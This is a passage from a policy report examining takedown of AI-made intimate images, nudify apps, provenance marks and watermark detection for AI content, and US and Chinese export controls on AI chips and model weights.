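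They reported 25 of the posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, which enforces the company's own policy. They reported the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that makes platforms remove infringing material promptly. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, after about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In three weeks, it removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

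X handled the copyright complaints in batches, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of complaints. But even if each account counts as one test, a split of five to none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The pictures X removed had no more views than the ones it left up, so low view counts, about eight on average, don't seem to explain why it left some up.

Copyright is still a poor remedy for most victims. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so it may not help someone whose abuser used a school photographer's picture. X also passes the complainant's full name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture. In an earlier trial by Qiwei and colleagues, reporting one copy did not lead X to remove identical copies, even from the same account.

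### The 48-hour rule

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required covered platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The requirement includes deepfakes and copies of the reported image, according to a government notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The University of Michigan School of Information lists the possible civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. The act is separate from Take It Down, NCMEC's fingerprinting service.

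The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, wrote to a dozen websites in May urging them to comply. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, gives instructions for victims whose request a platform has ignored. Neither the letters nor the instructions show how fast platforms now remove images. In June Harlan and Jo still described reporting systems as "opaque, inconsistent, and burdensome for survivors". Repeating the audit of X would be an easy way to measure whether the law has worked, because the old results provide a baseline.

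Even full compliance would leave many images up for longer than two days, because the 48 hours start when the victim complains. Someone who discovers a deepfake ten days after it was posted may have to wait until the twelfth day for its removal. She may also have to complain again if the abuser makes another. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of Grok's images on X, found that most of its confirmed cases involved a single target, and recommends that platforms look for repeated targeting of the same person.

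### Action against nudify apps

Removing individual pictures does not affect the apps that produce them. The apps depend on other businesses to find customers and collect money, and regulators can put pressure on those businesses.

Many users of nudifier apps find them through search engines and advertising. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of three obvious search terms in which Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to a nudifier within the first 20 results. Journalists have documented thousands of advertisements for these apps on Instagram.

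App stores supply the software and often process the payments. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) describes an October test that used accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy. Although Apple and Google prohibit nudify apps, the accounts had access to 135 apps that could undress people in photographs or put them in sexual videos. Removing an app from the store did not disable the copies already on the test phones.

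Together, the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Those totals may greatly overstate the trade in sexual deepfakes if they include apps with other uses, such as Grok. Sherman's opinion piece *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) attributes the $3.9 billion to Apple and Google, but the money is the apps' revenue, from which the stores take a commission.

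Legal pressure has led to some removals. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Apple said it had removed three and was closing the developers' accounts (InternetUA, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*, 2026). In its letters, the city said both companies had known for almost a year that they were processing payments for illegal purchases.

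Removing apps one by one is a slow way to stop developers who can publish them in bulk. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Wired investigation into a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites, many of which posed as everyday services such as language lessons. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens a week. Apple responded in November by strengthening its guidelines, which already banned nudify apps and hidden features. Tsai, a software developer, doubts that Apple's review can catch apps that change their behaviour after approval.

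Cutting off payments has had limited success too. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research showing that sites and creators often find other sources of income, such as smaller advertising networks or cryptocurrency.

Like the EU, Minnesota is trying to ban the technology itself. The state passed a law against nudification tools in 2026, and xAI sued in July to block it. Masnick, who writes about technology law and strongly dislikes such apps, argues that the law is probably unconstitutional because it is so broad.

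The available figures cannot show whether any of these actions reduced the use of nudify apps. The download and revenue totals are cumulative, so they would keep rising even if new downloads had halved after San Francisco's letters. Monthly figures would show such a fall, but researchers would also need data on visits to the apps' websites to tell whether users had gone there instead.

### What applies to AI-made content

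| Case | Speed | Coverage | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG | 24-hour limit after a complaint | Large social networks in Germany | Any move elsewhere did not cancel out the fall in attacks |
| Copyright complaints on X | 13 to 25 hours | The reported copy | Not measured |
| Nudity complaints on X | No removals in 21 days | None | None to measure |
| Closure of MrDeepfakes | Immediate | One site | Activity rose elsewhere, partly through growth |
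| App store removals | Some only after months of warnings | New downloads | New apps kept appearing; users' movements not measured |

The best evidence that removal can reduce harm comes from Germany's NetzDG law, but it may not apply to sexual deepfakes. Deleting hateful posts seems to have hindered groups that needed to organise, whereas a person with an app can make a deepfake alone. Removal could similarly hinder boards where people ask strangers to make deepfakes for them, although easier tools make that help less necessary.

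The audit of X used AI-made pictures, so it applies directly. It shows that X can remove the same pictures within a day or ignore them for weeks, depending on the legal basis of the complaint. The speed model applies to public posts but not to pictures shared privately. It also leaves out how easily an abuser with an image model can replace a deleted picture with a new one.

Apple and Google could help test whether removal reduces the use of nudifiers by removing the same apps in different countries in different weeks. Researchers could then compare installations, payments and visits to nudifier websites before and after each removal. A fall in installations without a matching rise in website visits would suggest that fewer people were using the tools.

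Support services could keep in touch with victims who ask a platform to remove pictures and agree to take part in a study. They could record how long each platform took, whether copies appeared elsewhere, and how the victim was doing several months later. Some requests will take longer only because they arrive when a platform has a backlog. Researchers could use these delays to compare fast and slow removals without deliberately delaying any requests.

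## Does marking AI content at its source help anyone downstream?

Someone has to recognise a picture as fake before a platform can remove it or a viewer can dismiss it. Provenance marks could make that easier. They are machine-readable records of where content came from, which a generator adds as it produces the content. A mark doesn't block anything, so it reduces harm only if it survives until somebody reads it and that person then acts differently.

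### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Companies call its records Content Credentials when they show them to the public.

When ChatGPT produces a picture, OpenAI's software writes a record of the company, the model and the time. It adds a fingerprint of the picture, which stops matching if even one pixel changes, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against the company's public certificate. If somebody then edits the picture in a program that supports the C2PA standard, the program records the changes, takes a new fingerprint and signs a second record that contains the first. A website can check the signatures, compare the picture with the newest fingerprint and show viewers the history.

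A valid signature proves that the key holder signed this record and that nobody has changed the picture since. The record itself could still be false, so the signature's value depends on how far people trust the signer. The signature also can't show that a caption is accurate, since a genuine photograph of one flood can circulate as a picture of another.

Cameras can sign their pictures too. In 2024 YouTube put its first "Captured with a camera" label on a video from Truepic, a company that makes authentication tools. According to PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024), getting the signed record from the camera to the viewer still took a careful workflow.

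### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it does not depend on a record attached to the file. Google DeepMind's SynthID hides a signal that people are not meant to notice in images, video, audio and text. For images, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and a second is trained to detect them. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes the signal as designed to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots.

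Watermark detection is easiest to explain with text. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token. In a simplified watermark, a secret key and the preceding words assign each possible token a 0 or a 1, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. The model draws two candidates and keeps the one with a 1, or either one if their digits match. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can count the 1s to detect the watermark.

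Unmarked text should have about 50% 1s. Suppose the two candidates turn out to be the same token half of the time, because the next word is almost certain. The watermark can't influence those choices. When the candidates differ, at least one of them has a 1 three quarters of the time, so the expected share of 1s in marked text is

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5%.

The detector flags a text if the text's count of 1s reaches a threshold. With a higher threshold, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more marked text.

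| Length of text | Threshold | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 117 | About 1% | About 89% |
| 200 tokens | 131 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 21% |
| 800 tokens | 461 | About 1 in 100,000 | Over 99% |

SynthID compares more candidates for each token than this example does, so it collects more evidence, but it has the same tradeoff. Short or predictable text is difficult for any watermark of this kind.

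According to OpenAI's guidance on ChatGPT images, metadata can carry more detail than a watermark, but a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. People can remove either.

### One picture, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a realistic picture of a flooded polling station and posts it the day before an election. The picture starts with two marks, a C2PA record and the SynthID watermark that OpenAI began adding in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Another generator might have added fewer. Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA records to pictures from its meta.ai site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

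A visible mark can warn viewers without a platform's help, but companies are giving users more control over whether it appears. In August 2026, Google began letting users leave its visible mark off AI content while keeping the hidden SynthID signal (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Without the visible mark, viewers depend more on someone else to read the hidden signal.

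Next, the person crops the picture in an editing program. If the program doesn't support C2PA, it may drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the picture. The watermark will probably survive, but the picture loses the details of which model made it and what happened to it afterwards.

A file's credentials can also disappear before it reaches the platform. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, could lose theirs in ordinary handling. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected whether a platform labelled a picture.

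The platform may then discard whatever marking is left. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one Sora video with intact credentials to eight platforms, all of which stripped them. In October 2025, Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator that some platforms read provenance records without showing them to users.

Finally, the viewer has to notice the label. YouTube was the only platform in the Post's test to disclose anything, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes a LinkedIn badge that shows the software or camera, the date and the issuer, but only when someone selects it.

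### How often platforms add a label

Four tests give some idea of how much AI content gets labeled. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined search results on TikTok and Instagram. The other testers posted AI content themselves.

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed it |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled (33%); Pinterest did best, at 55% |
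| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |
| AI Forensics | AI imagery in search results | TikTok about half; Instagram 23% of 13 posts |

The Post's single video is enough to show that the platforms were not preserving credentials, but not to estimate a labelling rate. Indicator's audits are better for estimating the rate, and the second one found improvement everywhere except Instagram. The search results include pictures from tools that add no mark, so they are closer to what users see, but 13 Instagram posts are far too few for a reliable percentage.

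The March audit also shows that the system can work. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026). YouTube, which Google owns, must therefore have missed only content from Google's or Meta's tools. A lack of coordination seems to explain these misses better than a technical barrier does.

YouTube may have improved since then. In May 2026 it announced that it would automatically label videos with significant AI use and put the labels where viewers are more likely to see them, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Another audit could check whether it has. That audit should also include real photographs, because Indicator posted only AI content and couldn't measure how often platforms wrongly label genuine pictures.

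### Checking a picture yourself

A suspicious viewer or a journalist can upload the polling station picture to a detector. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies that make AI generators. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven seemed to have no public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

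Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the tool covers content from four companies and bars bulk queries. It therefore suits a journalist checking one picture better than a platform checking millions.

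A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. If OpenAI's tool finds a mark, the file was generated by or exported from an OpenAI product. If it finds nothing, the file may still be OpenAI's, because an older model may have made it or the mark may have degraded, as OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns. The file may also have come from another company's generator or a camera.

### What labels do to viewers

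The Post cites research by Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara that found labels effective at informing people that content is fake. But people who know that AI made something may still believe its message or share it.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, a 2024 paper by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports two experiments in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain judged news headlines, some labelled as AI-generated. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, but the effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

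The label reduced the credibility of true headlines as well as false ones. If it reduced both about equally, and true and false AI headlines are equally likely to be labelled, the label's Targetedness Ratio is only about 1. A newspaper that uses AI to summarise accurate reporting would then lose as much credibility as a propagandist. Labels on pictures may work differently, because people are more inclined to treat a photograph as evidence that something happened.

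Labels may also make unlabelled content more believable. *The Implied Truth Effect*, a 2020 paper by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, tested this with fact-checkers' warnings on false headlines. In one experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Those who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Those who saw warnings on some false headlines would consider sharing 16.1% of the ones with a warning and 36.2% of the ones without.

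With these figures, warnings reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if they cover enough of them. If a share *p* gets a warning, people share

16.1% × *p* + 36.2% × (1 − *p*).

This falls below the original 29.8% when *p* is above about 32%. The platforms in Indicator's first audit labelled 33% of the AI posts, just above that threshold. The comparison is loose, because an AI label is weaker than a fact-checker's warning, and people who rarely see labels may read less into a missing one. Still, it is a reason to doubt that labelling only some AI posts is always better than labelling none.

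In the same study, the effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. That is a reason to sign real photographs as well as AI-made images. But a camera's signature verifies less than a fact-checker does, because it doesn't verify the claim somebody attaches to the picture.

### The laws now in force

Marking was mostly voluntary until August 2026, when rules in the European Union and California took effect on the same day.

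| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act; first duties under the California AI Transparency Act |
| 2 December 2026 | The EU's marking duty extends to systems already on the market before August |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories of the EU code must have a way to make their watermark detectors work together |
| 2027 | California's duties for large platforms and for sites that host AI systems |
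| 2028 | California's duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. Businesses and public bodies that use such a system to make a deepfake must label it visibly by the time someone first sees it, so they can't rely on a hidden mark. They must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

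A voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, keep existing metadata when their system transforms someone else's content, and offer a free detector. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that no current technology combines the effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability set out in the act. For free-form text, the code calls only for a watermark, and only when the text is at least 200 tokens long, according to Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. The European Commission's list of signatories (2026) does not include xAI or Stability AI, but the law applies to companies whether or not they sign.

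California's AI Transparency Act requires generators with more than a million monthly users to add provenance information to images, video and audio, but not text, and to offer a free detector, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains. State authorities can seek penalties, but Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private individuals can't sue.

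Article 50 does not require social networks to show the marks on their users' posts, even though audits found that many marks were lost there. Starting in 2027, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an amendment to the original law, will require large platforms to look for provenance data and show users that it exists, and will bar them from knowingly removing it.

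The EU's labelling duty also exempts personal use, so someone who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media in a private capacity doesn't have to label it, though other laws may prohibit the picture. The person in the polling station example would probably be exempt.

### Harms that depend on deception

A label is most likely to help when the harm depends on people mistaking AI content for a record of real events. The polling station picture could keep voters at home only if they believed it. The same is true of invented people. Fast Company Middle East's *AI labels were supposed to help users spot fakes* describes Emily Hart, an attractive young supporter of Donald Trump's MAGA movement who was actually created by a 22-year-old male medical student in India. She had thousands of followers, and some of her posts had millions of views. With a clear label on every picture, the account might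 have lost much of its audience.

Some deception, such as phishing, doesn't depend on whether AI was involved. If honest companies also write their emails with AI, a mail filter can't use a watermark to tell those emails from phishing, and blocking all marked text would block a lot of legitimate email.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) does most of its harm without deceiving anyone. The teenager in the yearbook case is humiliated even if every classmate knows the picture is fake. A label might limit the damage to her reputation among people who would otherwise think it real, but it does not restore her control over how others see her body. Accordingly, the European Union bans systems that make these pictures, rather than relying on a label.

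A mark can help platforms spot AI-made CSAM and help police trace whoever made it. It could also help analysts separate AI-made files from other CSAM, because companies label few of the AI-made files they report to NCMEC as such. But police could not treat a mark as proof that no child was involved, since an altered photograph of a real child would carry one too.

### Pictures that never had a mark

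The companies that mark their output most thoroughly also tend to filter it, so abusers who want a sexual picture of a classmate have a reason to use an open-weight model on their own computer, which may add no mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that OpenAI's measures do nothing about images from less scrupulous sources.

European law covers only part of this problem. The duty to mark applies to complete AI systems, including open-source ones, but according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, the Commission's guidelines only encourage developers who release an open-source model on its own to build in a mark. A company that turns the model into a nudifier app under its own name would have to mark the app's output, but a person running the model at home for private use would not.

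From 2027, California will bar hosting sites from knowingly offering generative systems that don't add the required disclosures. That could make systems that mark their output the default for casual users, but it can't affect copies people have already downloaded.

Audits that use only well-known generators could miss a shift to tools that don't mark their output. Suppose a platform labels 67% of pictures from tools that add marks and no others. If 600 of 1,000 deceptive pictures come from tools that add marks, the platform labels 402 of them. If their makers switch tools and that number falls to 100, the platform labels 67. An auditor who posted pictures from ChatGPT would measure 67% both times. Viewers who had grown used to seeing labels might find the 933 unlabeled pictures more convincing.

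### Measuring whether marks reduce harm

According to Indicator, companies have applied billions of AI labels, but that number measures activity, not the effect on viewers. A platform could measure that effect by hiding the labels from a small, random group of users for a few weeks. Researchers would then compare how often each group shared false AI pictures that the platform had labeled and false pictures that it had not. If users who saw the labels shared fewer of the first kind but more of the second, the net benefit would be the decrease minus the increase.

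Sharing is only a step towards harm. To measure the harm from fraud that relies on invented people, the same experiment could run for longer and compare how many users in each group report losing money. The platform would need to include a very large number of users, because few people fall for such a fraud in a given month. It would also have to show the labels to everyone as soon as a clear benefit appeared.

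For NCII, researchers could follow cases that victims report and record whether the picture carried a mark, whether the platform or the police used that mark, and how long the picture stayed up. If almost none of the pictures have a mark, better tools for detecting marks will not help these victims.

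## How long can export controls keep a dual-use technology from others?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a ban on dangerous open releases, which would have to hold in rival countries too. Governments have long tried to keep technology from their rivals with export controls, which restrict the sale or transfer of listed items to other countries. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful, often military, uses.

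In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the export control list. Nvidia's H100, a chip for training and running AI models, is listed under 3A090. A company that wants to sell H100s to a Chinese customer must apply for a licence and state who will use the chips and for what. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The restriction still applies after the sale, so a dealer in a third country also needs a licence to resell the chip to China. Each deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS also lists foreign companies that need a licence for almost any American technology, including Huawei, China's biggest maker of AI chips.

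### Goods, chips, software and weights

Physical goods are the easiest to control. A centrifuge for enriching uranium is difficult to build, and inspectors can count the machines in a plant.

Chips are small and valuable, which makes them tempting to smuggle. But the buyer can't copy them, only a few factories can make the best ones, and a large cluster needs a building with cooling equipment that satellites can see. However, a company can use a chip without possessing it by renting time on one over the internet.

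Software can cross a border in seconds, and each copy works as well as the original. Model weights are also files. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But serving a model that size to many users takes a lot of expensive hardware, so controls on chips also limit what people can do with weights they already have.

### Three precedents

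In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software. American companies could generally sell foreigners only products with keys of up to 40 bits, but they could sell products with 128-bit keys at home. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

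Foreign customers could buy stronger encryption outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, a 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues, counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. American code also reached other countries. The rules did not cover printed books, so the makers of the encryption program PGP published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a working program.

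The government dropped most of these controls in January 2000. They may have let intelligence agencies read messages for longer, but no public record shows how much longer. The damage to security is better documented. In March 2015 researchers found that more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the weak export keys, which let attackers break some encrypted connections.

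The second precedent comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export lists. In December 2013 its members added systems for creating and operating "intrusion software", after European companies sold spyware to repressive governments. The entry also covered technology for developing such software, so a researcher who sent a phone maker a working demonstration of a flaw might be exporting a controlled item. When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. The same year, HP withdrew as sponsor of a phone-hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications.

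For several years, the Wassenaar entry caused trouble for defenders without reliably stopping the spyware companies it was aimed at. Members did not exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyberattacks until 2017, and the American rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Spyware makers could keep exporting if their governments approved. Italy gave one of them, Hacking Team, a broad export licence and did not revoke it until 2016.

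In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that started dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 and ten that started later. All seven early projects succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the later ones had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average. The 17-year average understates the slowdown because it leaves out the projects that had not produced a weapon.

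The main nuclear suppliers began coordinating their export controls in the mid-1970s, so the controls could explain part of the extra ten years. Hymans mostly blames bad management by the governments running the later projects. Matthew Kroenig gives more weight to foreign supply. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), a statistical study, he found that states that received sensitive help, such as assistance with an enrichment plant, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that did not.

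### AI chips since October 2022

AI chips resemble the nuclear case more than the encryption one, because a country that can't buy them has to build an industry to make them. The American controls are meant to limit China's computing power, or compute. As CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues, the controls are more about advanced AI systems than semiconductors.

The rules have changed often. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes a halt to one chip's sales that lasted only three months.

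| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It extends this to slower versions that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| January 2025 | It issues a worldwide licensing system that includes some model weights |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
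| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the January rule |
| July 2025 | The administration reverses the halt on the H20 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | BIS approves hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers |
| November 2026 | It restricts data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies |

A new export control doesn't take away the chips a country already has. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

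### What Huawei's largest sites can do

The most detailed public evidence on China's capacity comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres.

Researchers measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat those units could remove, which limits how much power the servers can use. They found four buildings suitable for AI, with a capacity of 286 megawatts, and signs that three were running. They then used Huawei's sales when each building opened to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

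Together, the chips at Horinger are as powerful as about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, has about 14 times that much computing power, and would still have about eight times as much as Horinger if the top of the interval were correct. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

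That comparison covers only one Chinese campus, and two others may match or slightly exceed it. National totals are much less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own building-by-building count is over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. The count includes data centres of every kind, but the American lead is a little over twofold in total capacity and 14-fold between the leading AI sites, which suggests that China is shorter of good chips than of buildings or electricity.

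Memory is the tightest limit on making more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over that period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 gaps (11 × 9), Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

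### Licensed, rented and smuggled chips

China also has access to many foreign chips. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records showing that BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on a Defense Department list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some of the approved buyers only after their licences had cleared. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

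An approval does not show that a chip was delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". If all the chips arrived and each was about as fast as an H100, they would provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, which provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents. On these figures, six months of American licences covered more computing power than all of those 910Cs.

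Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which was mostly legal until November. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began mapping these arrangements after the release of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, drew attention to them. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using remote computing to get around its existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS also extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the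 risk that buyers there would divert chips to China.

Smuggling is harder to measure because the people involved hide it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, about nine times the power that Epoch estimates for the chips running at Horinger. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

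If he is right, the controls displaced much of the trade rather than stopping it. They may still have had some effect, because a smuggled or rented chip may cost more and be harder to obtain reliably than one bought openly.

### Time gained, or a faster substitute

People who think the controls bought time emphasise how far behind Chinese production remains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. It adds that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The approvals so far cover less than a third of that number.

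Software also holds Chinese chips back. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes their programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders tempered hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

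The opposing argument is that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes how the company compensates for weaker chips by connecting many of them into large systems, which it sells in a country that increasingly requires local hardware. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to people familiar with the project cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. A Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Huawei has an interest in that claim,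 and Epoch's production estimates contradict it.

Both cases could be true, because controls could leave China short of chips for several years but with a stronger chip industry afterwards. The answer would then depend on which years matter most.

Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. Huawei launched its first big AI training chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019, three years before the October 2022 rule, and Beijing was already subsidising domestic chipmakers, so some substitution would have happened anyway. Chinese companies also postponed the shortage by stockpiling chips and memory before restrictions took effect. The United States then repeatedly loosened and tightened the rules, so researchers have no long period under a single policy to study.

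A country can train an excellent model and still lack the chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of people or run large numbers of AI agents, so the quality of Chinese models isn't enough to show how long export controls can work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year while still having far less compute.

### Controls on the weights themselves

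The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American export regulation to list model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies in allied countries. Published weights were exempt, so a developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights.

BIS announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove the entry for weights until November 2026. The rule therefore offers no evidence on whether controlling weights works. The exemption does show that the rule could have done little about open releases. The rule was better suited to preventing deliberate transfers, while stopping theft depends on the developer's own security. The government can still restrict a particular hosted model, as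 it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its own export control list, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 would be prohibited exports and 26 restricted. The prohibitions would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

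The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day Beijing proposed the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Because Chinese developers release the best open-weight models, how Beijing licenses their export could have a greater effect on what people everywhere can download than the American rule would have had.

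### How far behind open-weight models are

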